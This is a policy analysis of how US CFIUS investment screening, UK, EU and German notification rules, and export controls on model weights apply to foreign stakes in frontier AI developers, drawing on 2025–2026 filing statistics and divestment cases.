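Funds from Abu Dhabi and Singapore are likely to have the longest records, and QIA one of the shortest. A fund that always invests passively doesn't build a record, however much it invests in American companies.

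As Treasury describes it, the program speeds up reviews without changing the duty to file. A known investor would still have to submit its deal to get safe harbor. Faster reviews might persuade a fund that would otherwise have settled for passive shares to ask for a board seat and file. CFIUS would then see more deals, but foreign governments would also have more board seats at American AI companies. HSF Kramer considers the program's practical benefits uncertain so far.

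### What the 2025 figures can and cannot show

Parties described 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 as mandatory, so the other 89 were voluntary. Parties do file when the law doesn't require it, at least when a five-page form is enough.

CFIUS does not publish how many notices were mandatory. Seven of the 207 notices concerned real estate, for which filing is never mandatory, but any number of the other 200 might have been. The year's total of mandatory filings is therefore between 51 and 251, or 15 to 72 percent of all 347 filings, which is too wide a range to be very useful.

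CFIUS also counted 166 transactions involving critical-technology companies, whether or not the filing was mandatory. For example, a Japanese company's purchase of an American chip designer is included even if no export license would be needed for Japan and the filing was optional. The figure also counts a deal more than once if the parties withdrew and refiled it, or started with a declaration and then filed a notice.

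The method behind the figure could also miss some companies. Makers of commercial technology don't have to register with the Commerce Department, so the department compared CFIUS filings with its own records of license applications and classification requests. A young company that has never applied for a license or requested a classification could make a controlled product and not appear in those records.

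None of the figures isolates AI. CFIUS sorts American companies by their industry codes, and those codes have no category for AI developers. Anthropic's prospectus uses an older system and gives the code for prepackaged software. In the system CFIUS uses, a frontier developer could plausibly belong to any of these industries:

| Industry of the American company | Declarations, 2025 | Notices, 2025 |
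|---|---|---|
| Software publishing | 4 | 20 |
| Computer systems design | 8 | 20 |
| Scientific research and development | 10 | 12 |
| Computing infrastructure and data processing | 2 | 6 |

Any investments in frontier developers would probably be among these 82 filings, along with many deals for biotechnology laboratories and accounting software. The number of frontier developer investments could be zero or a dozen.

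CFIUS's country figures suggest, though only weakly, that QIA had not filed for its Anthropic stake by the end of 2025. QIA first invested in Anthropic in September of that year. In all of 2025, CFIUS counted one declaration and no notices from Qatari investors. It also counted one Qatari transaction involving a critical-technology company, which must be the same case. That company could be Anthropic only if it was identified in the government's export records as a maker of critical technology, perhaps because of the encryption in its products. The declaration more likely concerned another company.

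A passive stake with no filing fits the numbers best, but other explanations are possible. QIA could have filed in 2026, or invested through an entity that CFIUS assigned to another country. CFIUS could also have received a filing and decided that the investment was outside its authority, in which case the tables would leave it out. The same method doesn't work for GIC, because CFIUS counted 23 filings from Singapore in 2025 and any of them might have been for Anthropic. QIA's two 2026 investments will be in that year's figures, which CFIUS will probably publish in the summer of 2027.

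## How well does CFIUS find transactions that nobody reported?

Nobody knows how many deals go unreported, so the share that CFIUS finds is also unknown. A remedy can come long after a deal closes. Two recent cases ended with a presidential order, one 20 months after closing and the other more than five years after. Large investments in frontier developers are much easier to find because the press reports them, but CFIUS still has to learn what rights the investor received.

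### From a lead to an official inquiry

A "non-notified" transaction is one that may fall under CFIUS's authority but that the parties didn't file. In 2025, CFIUS found its leads through referrals from other agencies, public tips, classified reporting, the media, notifications from Congress, commercial databases and companies that reported themselves. One unreported deal that came to light through a public tip in 2024 ended with a presidential order, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*.

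Commercial databases are better at showing that a deal happened than at showing its terms. For a separate annual study, CFIUS used PitchBook, a financial database, and other sources to identify 13 mergers and acquisitions in 2025 by investors from Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Treasury staff could not find a public price for ten of them. The terms of minority stakes are probably even harder to find, since companies are more likely to announce acquisitions.

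CFIUS investigates few of the potential non-notified transactions it identifies. In 2025 it identified "thousands" and investigated 90 of them to decide which deserved an official inquiry. Treasury then opened 62 inquiries, in which it contacts the parties and asks for information. It requested a filing in nine cases, and in two more the parties filed after Treasury contacted them but before it requested a filing.

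Treasury contacts the parties to an unreported deal only if CFIUS may have authority over the deal and the deal may raise national security considerations. If the parties' answers confirm that CFIUS has authority, it can request a filing but doesn't have to. An inquiry that ends without a filing doesn't give the parties safe harbor, so CFIUS can come back to the deal later.

In November 2024, Treasury issued a rule that raised the maximum penalties and expanded the information it can require about unfiled deals. Before then, it could require the parties to provide what it needed to decide whether CFIUS had authority over the deal. It can now also require information on whether the deal raises national security concerns and whether a filing was mandatory. The rule also expanded CFIUS's use of subpoenas, including against people who are not parties to the deal, and allowed penalties for false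 answers given before any review begins. CFIUS could use these powers to demand the private agreements between an AI developer and a foreign fund investing in it.

CFIUS also needs people who can judge the answers. In 2025 Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis, staffed by scientists, engineers and data specialists. HSF Kramer, in *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026), expects the office to bring closer technical scrutiny of deals in AI, semiconductors and other sensitive fields.

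### The figures since 2022

CFIUS's search for unreported transactions produced less in 2025 than in 2024. Cleary Gottlieb's *CFIUS Releases 2024 Annual Report* (2025) and White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways* compile the figures for earlier years.

| Year | Official inquiries | Filings requested | Share of inquiries that led to a request | Filed after contact, without a request |
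|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 84 | About 11 | 13 percent | – |
| 2023 | 60 | 13 | 22 percent | 3 |
| 2024 | 76 | 12 | 16 percent | 5 |
| 2025 | 62 | 9 | 15 percent | 2 |

Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025* (2026), another law firm's analysis, offers two explanations for the decline. The government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025, disrupted the agencies that help Treasury assess unreported deals, and CFIUS may also be choosing its cases more carefully.

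A rough calculation suggests that the shutdown could account for the whole drop in investigations and about two-thirds of the drop in inquiries. The shutdown lasted 43 days, or about 12 percent of the year. If CFIUS had kept to its 2024 pace and stopped completely for those days, it would have investigated about 86 deals, down from 98 in 2024, and opened about 67 inquiries. It actually investigated 90 and opened 62. The effect may have lasted longer than 43 days, because staff returned to a backlog of filed cases with legal deadlines, and there are no such deadlines for finding unfiled ones.

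The second explanation also has some support. CFIUS turned 78 percent of its investigations into official inquiries in 2024 but only 69 percent in 2025, and it describes its approach as "targeted." Still, these are small numbers. CFIUS opened even fewer inquiries in 2023, a year without a long shutdown, and it warns against reading trends into its annual data.

None of these figures measures how many deals CFIUS misses. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, CFIUS investigated fewer than 5 percent of the deals it identified. That rate may be reasonable, because a database search will return many foreign purchases of restaurants and warehouses. But analysts may also be discarding some deals that a closer look would show to be dangerous. Finding out would require investigating a random sample of the discarded deals, and CFIUS has published no such test.

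### Two missed mandatory filings

In 2025, CFIUS made two formal findings that parties had failed to submit a mandatory filing. It has not named the companies or disclosed whether it fined them. It was still investigating other possible failures, some of which the parties had reported themselves.

The two findings may concern deals from earlier years, so dividing them by the number of mandatory filings in 2025 wouldn't give a rate of noncompliance. But they show that CFIUS enforces the duty to file as well as the conditions it sets. None of the penalties listed for 2024 in Thompson Hine's *Treasury Releases Annual CFIUS Report* (2025) was for failing to file. Four were for breaking mitigation agreements and one was for false statements in a filing.

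Enforcement of this kind puts little extra pressure on private foreign investors in a frontier developer that has no critical technology, because they are not required to file.

### Jupiter Systems

Jupiter Systems, a California company, makes hardware and software that arrange many video feeds across a wall of screens. Its customers include American defense and intelligence agencies. Suirui, a Chinese video-communications company, bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese electronics company Foxconn on February 28, 2020, and did not tell CFIUS.

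The Department of Justice's complaint in a later lawsuit, *United States of America v. Suirui Group Co., Ltd* (2026), gives an unusually full account of what followed. CFIUS requested a filing in March 2024, four years after the purchase. The complaint doesn't explain how or when CFIUS learned of the deal. The companies didn't file until October. In December, CFIUS told them that someone could tamper with Jupiter's products to reach data or disable critical systems, and it proposed conditions, which the companies rejected.

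In January 2025, CFIUS rejected the filing because the companies had answered its questions late. They refused to file again and stopped responding. Treasury started a review without them on April 7, and on July 8 President Trump ordered Suirui to sell Jupiter within 120 days.

Suirui had not sold Jupiter by February 3, 2026, the deadline after two extensions, and the Department of Justice sued six days later. This was the department's first suit to enforce a presidential order of this kind. On May 26 the court put Jupiter under a receiver, an independent manager who runs the company while the case continues.

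Suirui argued that the government couldn't credibly claim an urgent danger after waiting so many years, and that nobody had shown any misuse of Jupiter's products. The court disagreed. According to *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, the judge accepted that the risk came from Suirui's control of the company, so the government did not need evidence of misconduct. The ruling is preliminary, and Suirui has appealed. But it suggests that investors can't rely on a deal's age for protection, so the rule that CFIUS's authority over unfiled deals never expires has some practical effect.

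The delay also hurt Jupiter. In June 2026 the receiver reported that the company would run out of cash by mid-July. By then Suirui had lost control of Jupiter but still owned it, more than six years after buying it.

### Emcore's chip business

The second case moved faster. HieFo, a Chinese-owned company based in California, bought the optical-chip business of Emcore, a New Jersey corporation, on April 30, 2024, according to Hogan Lovells' *US forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer*. The parties did not file before closing. They filed only after CFIUS's non-notified team had investigated the purchase, according to a Treasury statement quoted by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

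On January 2, 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo to give up the U.S. chips business it had acquired by July 1, unless CFIUS extended the deadline, according to Debevoise's *President Trump Orders Chinese Acquirer to Divest U.S. Chips Business* (2026).

| | Jupiter Systems | Emcore's chip business |
|---|---|---|
| Deal closed | February 28, 2020 | April 30, 2024 |
| How CFIUS got a filing | It requested one in March 2024 | The parties filed after it investigated |
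| Presidential order | July 8, 2025 | January 2, 2026 |
| Time from closing to order | 5 years and 4 months | 20 months |
| First deadline to sell | November 5, 2025 | July 1, 2026 |
| Time from closing to that deadline | 5 years and 8 months | 26 months |

In Jupiter's case, three-quarters of the time between the acquisition and the order had passed before CFIUS requested a filing, so earlier detection would have helped much more than a faster review. The Emcore case may be a sign that detection has improved, but one case is weak evidence.

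These two cases are probably slower than average. Most investors who run into trouble with CFIUS negotiate a sale or accept conditions before the case reaches the President, and Freshfields notes that voluntary sales are usually quicker. But deals that CFIUS never finds are never remedied, and the table cannot include them.

The two orders also appear to be the only presidential decisions on cases that CFIUS reviewed in 2025. Together with the 2024 case that began with a public tip, they make up three of the four presidential decisions in CFIUS's figures for those two years, and all three involved unreported deals. One reason may be that a buyer that files before closing can still drop the deal and lose little if CFIUS objects, while a buyer that has already paid for the business has much more to lose.

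### What a divestment order can't take back

A divestment order works well when the danger comes from continued ownership. Once Suirui no longer controls Jupiter, it can't order Jupiter's engineers to put a back door in next year's product. The order is less effective against risks from anything the buyer has already copied.

The President tried to deal with copies of source code in the Jupiter order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Jupiter Systems, LLC by Suirui International Co., Limited* (Federal Register, 2025). The order required Suirui to stop accessing Jupiter's source code and technical information immediately. After selling Jupiter, Suirui must certify that it has destroyed or handed over all the nonpublic source code it was required to give up, including copies, and CFIUS can require an audit to check.

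These terms would be hard to enforce against a buyer who wanted to cheat. The order gives American officials the right to inspect the companies' premises in the United States, but not in Beijing. An auditor can confirm that a company deleted the copies it admits to having, but proving that no other copy exists is close to impossible because a set of model weights fits on a few ordinary hard drives.

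Suirui may also keep assets that Jupiter's subsidiaries in Hong Kong and Shenzhen acquired or created after the purchase. If a president used the same terms for an AI developer, the buyer might keep a new model that a foreign subsidiary had trained with the developer's methods. A president could write a stricter order, but enforcing it abroad would still depend on a foreign company's cooperation.

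Know-how is harder to recover than files. One of the two risks CFIUS identified in the Emcore case was access to the company's "intellectual property, proprietary know-how, and expertise." HieFo had owned the business for 20 months by the time of the order. HieFo can return patents and equipment, but its staff will still know how to make the chips. The same would be true of an investor's engineers who had learned how a frontier developer prepares its training data or keeps a very large training run stable.

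The delays look worse for AI because models age quickly. A copied model may be well behind the best ones after 20 months. That limits how long the copy is useful, but it also means an order at that point comes after most of the damage. Training methods probably stay valuable for longer.

This argument is weaker for the investments in frontier developers described so far. The large state funds seem to hold small stakes with few rights, and nothing in the public record suggests that any of them has seen weights or training code. The argument applies mainly to investors who buy a whole company or negotiate technical access. Even if CFIUS finds a deal that gives an investor a small stake and technical access, that access alone may not give it authority over the deal.

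### What CFIUS can learn from the news

CFIUS can learn of GIC's investment in Anthropic and SoftBank's in OpenAI without a filing, because the companies announced the deals and CFIUS regularly gets leads from the media. An investment of several billion dollars in a well-known AI company is much easier to notice than the Jupiter purchase was.

What the announcement leaves out is most of what CFIUS would need to decide whether it has authority.

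| Fact | Would a typical news report include it? | Why it matters to CFIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the round and main investors | Yes | It shows that there is a deal to look at |
| Each investor's share of the votes | Seldom | A foreign government's fund may have to file at 25 percent |
| Right to a director or board observer | Sometimes | It can bring a small stake under CFIUS's authority |
| Right to technical information | Almost never | So can this, if the developer makes a critical technology |
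| Owners behind the investor | Seldom | An owner with 25 percent counts in the export-license test |

Two funds can buy the same shares at the same price in the same round, but a side letter (a private agreement with one investor) may give only one of them the right to send an observer to board meetings. Information rights can also differ, with some covering only quarterly accounts and others including technical reports. Nobody outside the deal can tell which of these rights an investor has.

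Indirect owners can be just as hard to see. In the Jupiter case, CFIUS found that a company on an American list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). Freshfields identifies China Mobile as the company with that right. A headline announcing that Suirui had bought Jupiter would not have revealed the indirect interest or the right to appoint a director. For the Emcore deal, a headline such as "California company buys New Jersey chip business" would not even have suggested a foreign buyer.

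CFIUS can get most of these facts by asking, especially since the 2024 rule. A report that a Gulf state fund has invested in a frontier developer is reason enough to send questions, and the developer would be foolish to lie. So for the largest developers, the lack of a mandatory filing probably delays CFIUS more than it prevents it from learning the facts.

That time still matters because a mandatory filing reaches CFIUS before closing, when the investor has seen little and CFIUS can set conditions in advance. A press release often comes out after the investor has paid. If CFIUS then takes three months to ask questions and get answers, a new board observer may already have attended a meeting or two. Each inquiry also takes staff time, and CFIUS opened only 62 in 2025 across all industries.

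### Smaller and newer developers

A young laboratory that raises $40 million from a few funds, one of them with foreign backers, is much easier to miss. It may not announce the round. If it does, the announcement will name the lead investor and perhaps describe the rest as "others." The founders may never have heard of CFIUS, and the company doesn't publish a prospectus, which would have to describe its owners.

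Such a company also has less to steal. It probably has no frontier model, and it can't train one without raising far more money, which would attract attention. By the time it has weights worth stealing, CFIUS will very likely know about it. But its early investors will still have whatever rights they negotiated before CFIUS noticed the company.

Small companies are more worrying when they have a specialized model or an important new method. A ten-person company with an unusually good system for finding software vulnerabilities could matter a lot to a foreign intelligence service without needing a billion dollars. So could a group of researchers who had found a much cheaper way to train large models. CFIUS's new technical office might recognize the importance of such a company, but only if someone, most likely an employee or a competitor, told it about the deal.

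CFIUS can also miss sales by failing companies. In *Order Requires Chinese Acquirer to Divest From US Technology Company*, the law firm Paul, Weiss concludes from the Emcore case that small asset purchases and bankruptcy sales can interest CFIUS if they give access to sensitive capabilities. An AI startup that runs out of money may sell its weights, code and training records to the highest bidder, and its creditors will want a quick sale. CFIUS could review a foreign takeover, but the filing may well be optional, the sale may be too small to make the news, and the buyer can copy everything on the first day.

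## How do other countries decide which AI investments must be notified?

Some governments list sensitive industries and require buyers to report large stakes in companies in those industries, whether or not the companies make anything subject to export controls. The United Kingdom has listed AI since January 2022. Buyers often need approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company that develops AI there, but the known foreign stakes in frontier developers are well below that.

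### The British rule

The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires government approval for certain acquisitions in 17 areas of the economy. The government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on notifiable acquisitions* lists AI as one of these areas, along with defense, energy, quantum technologies and synthetic biology.

The duty applies when a buyer's share of a company's equity or votes rises above 25 or 50 percent, or reaches 75 percent. It also applies if the buyer gets enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution on the company's affairs. The buyer must notify the Investment Security Unit, which has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full review. The buyer can't complete the purchase until the government approves it.

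The UK's duty to notify applies regardless of the buyer's nationality, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). A London pension fund must notify on the same terms as a Chinese state company.

The company being bought doesn't have to be British either. Bristows' *AI an issue of national security* explains that an overseas company can be in scope if it does business from a British office or research facility, or supplies customers in Britain. The government intends to focus on companies and assets based in the country, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London. If the staff there do the listed AI work, a private investor buying 30 percent of either company might need British approval, even though filing with CFIUS could be optional.

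The main sanction also differs. Under the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act guidance on acquisitions*, a notifiable acquisition completed without approval is void, so in law the buyer never acquired the shares. In the United States, an unreported purchase stays valid unless the government intervenes. Voidness is probably a stronger deterrent than a fine for many buyers, because lenders are reluctant to lend against shares the borrower may not own.

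Britain can also fine a buyer up to £10 million or 5 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. After the government published its latest annual report in July 2026, White & Case reported that Britain had never fined a buyer for failing to notify. The Investment Security Unit found 42 possible offenses in the year to March 2026 and settled for assurances about future compliance, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026). A buyer who missed the requirement can apply afterwards to have the deal validated.

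### Which AI companies count

A company belongs to the AI sector if it does research into AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use it, for at least one of three purposes. *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* (2021), part of the regulations under the Act, lists them as:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cyber security.

*Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* defines AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive environments through data, interpret data with automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of a specific objective. Cognitive abilities include reasoning, communication, learning and planning.

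This definition of AI easily covers a large language model. The three purposes fit less well, since none mentions writing text or code. The regulations took effect ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A company whose model wrote only advertising copy might be outside the sector, but a frontier developer is almost certainly inside it, because its models recognize objects in images and find flaws in software, and it researches both.

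The purposes exclude few ordinary businesses. Buying 30 percent of a firm that develops doorbell cameras could require approval, because the cameras use AI to identify people. The law firm Kingsley Napley advised in 2024 that probably only a small subset of AI software would fall clearly outside the definition.

### The plan to narrow the definition

In July 2025, the British government proposed a new definition of the AI companies covered by its mandatory notification rules. It wanted to drop companies that only use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool, and to add developers of systems that are unavailable to consumers, create or improve AI capabilities, or speed up computation.

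Twenty-five responses to the consultation dealt with AI. Some respondents thought the new version would still cover routine business activity. Some suggested a threshold based on computing power, which BIS had used to define the models covered by ECCN 4E091. Others wanted the rules on testing to cover only sensitive work, such as security tests of frontier models.

Under the UK Government's response of March 12, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), the AI sector will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems themselves. Most companies that license someone else's system or use AI for routine business will no longer be covered, nor will some minor modifications and testing. The planned changes don't include a computing threshold.

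A frontier developer creates AI systems, so it should fall more clearly within the new definition than the old one. But the change needs secondary legislation, and Baker McKenzie noted in August 2026 that the existing requirements would remain in force until that legislation was in place.

The government doesn't expect the reform to reduce notifications by much. It estimates that the changes to all sectors together could mean anything from 10 fewer notifications a year to 35 more, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

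### What the notifications produced

The government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, of which 1,135 were mandatory. The table combines figures from Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) and Baker McKenzie. A "final order" is a decision to impose conditions on a deal, block it or unwind it.

| Year to March | Notifications | Deals called in | Share of call-ins involving AI | Final orders | Deals blocked or unwound |
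|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 906 | – | 15 percent | 5 | 0 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 21 percent | 17 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 60 | 7 percent | 9 | 1 |

The percentages imply that the government called in about 12 AI deals in the year to March 2025 and about four the year after. Of the nine final orders in the latest year, none involved the AI sector, five involved advanced materials and three involved data infrastructure (a deal can belong to more than one sector). The one blocked deal was a joint venture between the British company Versarien and a Chinese materials company, according to Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026).

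AI was not among the three sectors with the most notifications. The third, critical suppliers to government, accounted for 20 percent, so AI accounted for at most that share, or about 255 notifications.

Baker McKenzie treats the changes in call-ins as an early sign of shifting government priorities, and the share involving data infrastructure rose from 11 to 30 percent. But only four AI deals were called in during the latest year, so the drop in AI call-ins could easily be chance. The official report doesn't explain particular call-in decisions, as Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) complains, so the four could have been model developers or makers of security cameras.

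### How many harmless deals get caught

The British government judges almost all the deals notified to it to be harmless. Goodwin calculates an intervention rate of 1.1 percent, counting the nine final orders and four deals that the parties abandoned after a call-in.

A similar calculation for CFIUS gives roughly 10 percent. In 2025, 34 of its 347 filings led to conditions, a deal abandoned over conditions, or a presidential order.

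The comparison makes the American system look better than it is, because parties who can choose whether to file tend to do so when they are worried. The same pattern appears in Britain, where Dechert reports that the government called in 10 percent of voluntary notifications but only 4 percent of mandatory ones. A low intervention rate would also result if the duty to notify deterred buyers from attempting risky deals.

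Even so, the British rule produces more notifications, and Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) describes the number as substantially higher than in comparable regimes. One reason is that British buyers have to notify too, and 72 percent of accepted notifications had a buyer with some link to Britain. The other 28 percent come to about 350, which is as many filings as CFIUS received from the whole world, even though the US economy is much larger.

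A buyer with a harmless deal can also wait eight weeks for a first decision. The Investment Security Unit took an average of 11 working days to accept a mandatory notification, up from seven the year before, and then used nearly all of the 30 working days it has to make that decision.

An export-license test avoids some of this by exempting buyers from countries to which the technology can be exported without a license. The British figures initially seem to support such a filter, since buyers linked to China accounted for 2 percent of notifications but 30 percent of call-ins and three of the nine final orders.

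But five of the nine orders involved buyers linked to Britain itself, and two each involved buyers linked to Germany and the United States. A rule that exempted allies might have missed some of those deals. It is hard to tell how many, because a buyer can be linked to more than one country. Baker McKenzie notes that the link may be to where the buyer is headquartered or to where its ultimate owners are. A British company with a Chinese owner could therefore count under both countries, and a test that considered the owner's nationality, as the American one does once the owner's stake reaches 25 percent, would still cover it.

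Notification doesn't remove the need to look for unreported deals either. The British government called in six deals that nobody had notified and issued final orders on three of them. That is a far higher rate than for notified deals, and it fits the American experience with Jupiter Systems and Emcore.

### The European Union and Germany

The European Union is moving from optional to compulsory screening. Its 2019 regulation lets member states screen foreign investments but doesn't require them to, though they must share information about the deals they do screen. It lists AI only as one of the critical technologies that governments may consider.

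The European Commission proposed a stricter regulation in January 2024. The proposal described AI by broad fields such as computer vision, language processing and object recognition. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on the revision in December 2025. The agreement requires every member state to screen foreign investments in a minimum list of areas, including AI, quantum technologies and semiconductors. Member states get more than a year to prepare once the regulation enters into force, so the new duty can't apply before 2027.

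The 2019 regulation sets no minimum percentage for the stake an investor must report. National laws set that threshold, and they also differ in how they describe AI.

Germany's description is unusual because it concerns what somebody could do with the product. Under rules adopted in 2021, most buyers from outside the EU must notify the government before they acquire 20 percent of the votes in a company that develops or makes certain AI products. The products must be capable of optimizing their own algorithms, and it must be possible to use them to automate at least one of these activities:

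- carrying out cyberattacks;
- impersonating people to spread targeted disinformation;
- analyzing speech, or identifying people remotely by their biometrics, for surveillance;
- analyzing data about people's movements, locations or communications for surveillance.

A frontier model can be misused in several of these ways whatever its developer intended, so the German list fits the security concern better than the British purposes do. It would also leave out most doorbell cameras, though perhaps not all. The self-optimization condition fits less well, because a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training and a developer could argue that its product doesn't optimize itself.

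### Why listing AI would still miss most stakes

The next table applies the British rule to the four investors used earlier, plus a private foreign company that buys 60 percent. It assumes that the developer does listed AI work in Britain and, for the American column, that it holds sensitive personal data but makes no critical technology.

| Investor | British duty to notify | American duty to file |
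|---|---|---|
| A: Japanese company, 3 percent, board observer | No | No |
| B: Emirati state fund, 2 percent, no special rights | No | No |
| C: Emirati state fund, 30 percent, board seat | Yes | Yes |
| D: Chinese-owned company, 1 percent, technical access | No | No |
| Private foreign company, 60 percent | Yes | No |

The two systems differ only in the last row. Listing AI as a sector means that a private buyer can't take over a developer without notifying the government. The American rules have a gap here, but listing AI doesn't address Investor D's technical access.

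SoftBank's 13 percent of OpenAI is about half the British threshold. The hypothetical investor that bought all of Anthropic's last three funding rounds would own about 20 percent, which is still below the British threshold. That stake would meet the German threshold, but none of the real investors is known to come close to it.

The British government can still call in a deal below 25 percent if it gives the buyer "material influence" over a company's policy, and White & Case notes that it can do so for up to five years after closing. It can also call in purchases and licenses of technology, even when no shares change hands. In 2022 it used this power to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. CFIUS generally has no authority over a license of that kind. But the parties don't have to notify any of these deals, so the government has to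 find them, just as CFIUS does.

A sector list can use triggers based on board seats and technical access instead of high thresholds, as the American pilot program of 2018 to 2020 did. With those triggers, a list that included AI developers would have caught Investors A and D. It would also have required many more filings than the British approach, because minority investors in young technology companies often ask for a board seat or an observer.

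## What would it take to make frontier AI a critical technology?

A new export control on model weights would make frontier AI a critical technology, and the Commerce Department could impose one without Congress. The department came close in June 2026, when it required export licenses for two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Some other changes would let CFIUS review more investments without requiring anyone to file, because the main filing requirement depends on whether the technology needs an export license as well as whether it is on the list of critical technologies.

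| Change | Who could make it | Has anyone proposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| New control-list entry for weights | BIS | Yes, and BIS briefly had one |
| Control under section 1758 | Commerce, working with other agencies | Yes, and Commerce used it on two models |
| A definition for CFIUS that doesn't depend on export controls | Congress | Only for related laws, it seems |
| Listing frontier developers as critical infrastructure | Treasury | Apparently not |
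| Lower thresholds for foreign governments | Treasury, down to a limit set by Congress | Apparently not |

### A new entry for model weights

BIS could restore a better-drafted version of ECCN 4E091. It would need to cite one of the qualifying reasons for control, such as regional stability, and choose the countries to which exports would require a license. The choice of countries matters most to investors.

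Before BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked it to restrict exports of closed "dual-use" models' weights to non-allied nations, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Release Strong Export Control Framework*. BIS instead required a license for exports to every country, with an exception for allies, but that exception doesn't count in the filing test. Investor A, the Japanese company with 3 percent and a board observer, would therefore have to file under BIS's rule, whereas filing would be optional under the group's proposal.

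Treasury could fix this itself by adding a fourth exception, for allies, to the filing test. BIS could then keep a worldwide license requirement without forcing every Japanese or German investor with a board seat to file.

Members of Congress have also tried to strengthen Commerce's powers. CoinGeek reported that Representatives McCaul, Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and Wild announced a bill in May 2024 to let the department control transfers of advanced AI systems. BIS issued its weights control eight months later without such a law, so it evidently thought it already had the power. In August 2026, two senators introduced four bills to tighten export controls, track China's AI capabilities and protect American technology from espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026).

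BIS could also act more quickly through a temporary classification, ECCN 0Y521, which holds items that have no permanent entry yet. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests this for models that meet published technical criteria. BIS used the classification for geospatial software in 2020. Officials would have to renew it every year, so they would review the criteria while they were still fairly recent.

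However, BIS can't create the filing duty without restricting exports. A developer that keeps weights in a data center in India to serve Indian customers might need a license, and so might one that employs foreign engineers in California. BIS would be imposing these restrictions partly to help CFIUS, which Treasury chairs, review investments.

The administration doesn't seem keen on a permanent control either. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days to review certain models before release, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release on the November rule that removed 4E091 discussed access to chips and servers but didn't mention weights.

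### What section 1758 would add

A technology controlled under section 1758 is a critical technology whatever reason BIS gives for the control. The statute also requires Commerce to require a license for, at least, countries under a U.S. embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under an arms embargo, so Investor D, the Chinese-owned company with technical access, would have to file under any section 1758 control that covered the developer's models.

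Several agencies identify the technologies together, after public notice and comment. The agencies must consider whether other countries are developing the same technology, how a control would affect research in the United States, and whether it would limit the technology's spread. An official who wanted to control model weights would have to explain what the control could achieve when Chinese developers publish strong models of their own, which is harder than showing that the technology is dangerous.

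As chair of CFIUS, Treasury can recommend technologies for this process based on what the committee has learned from its cases. This is probably Treasury's most direct way to push for a control on weights. The committee's annual report is supposed to describe any recommendations, but the public report for 2025 describes none. Treasury may have made none, or the description may be in the classified version that goes to Congress.

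### Eighteen days in June

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could receive its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied to every country and even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown cites reports that a company had warned officials about a way around the safeguards, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

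Two weeks later Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce then lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Lutnick relied on section 1758 and on a separate power over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Only section 1758 matters for CFIUS, because the military-intelligence power lets Commerce require a license for any item under its jurisdiction without making the item a critical technology.

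BIS had published ordinary rules under section 1758, Commerce's emerging-technology power, since at least 2022, including a control on certain chip-design software. An export-control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used this power before, but that is probably true only of using it by private letter.

If the letter was a valid use of section 1758, both models became critical technologies on June 12, and an export to an investor anywhere in the world would have needed a license. Even so, the timing rules would have spared almost everyone:

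- An investor who signed a binding agreement in May signed before the models counted as critical technology. This probably describes the funds in Anthropic's May round.
- An investor who signed on June 20 and closed in August would have reached the filing deadline in July, after the license requirement had ended.
- An investor who signed and closed between June 12 and June 30 could have needed to file. But the parties would have had to wait 30 days before closing, and by then the duty would have gone.

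It isn't clear that Commerce's letter was valid. House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

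Commerce also treated answering a foreign user's prompts as an export, which contradicts three BIS advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress at the time, would give BIS explicit power over remote access. A CFIUS filing rule wouldn't require the bill, because the filing test can be based on a hypothetical export of the weights themselves.

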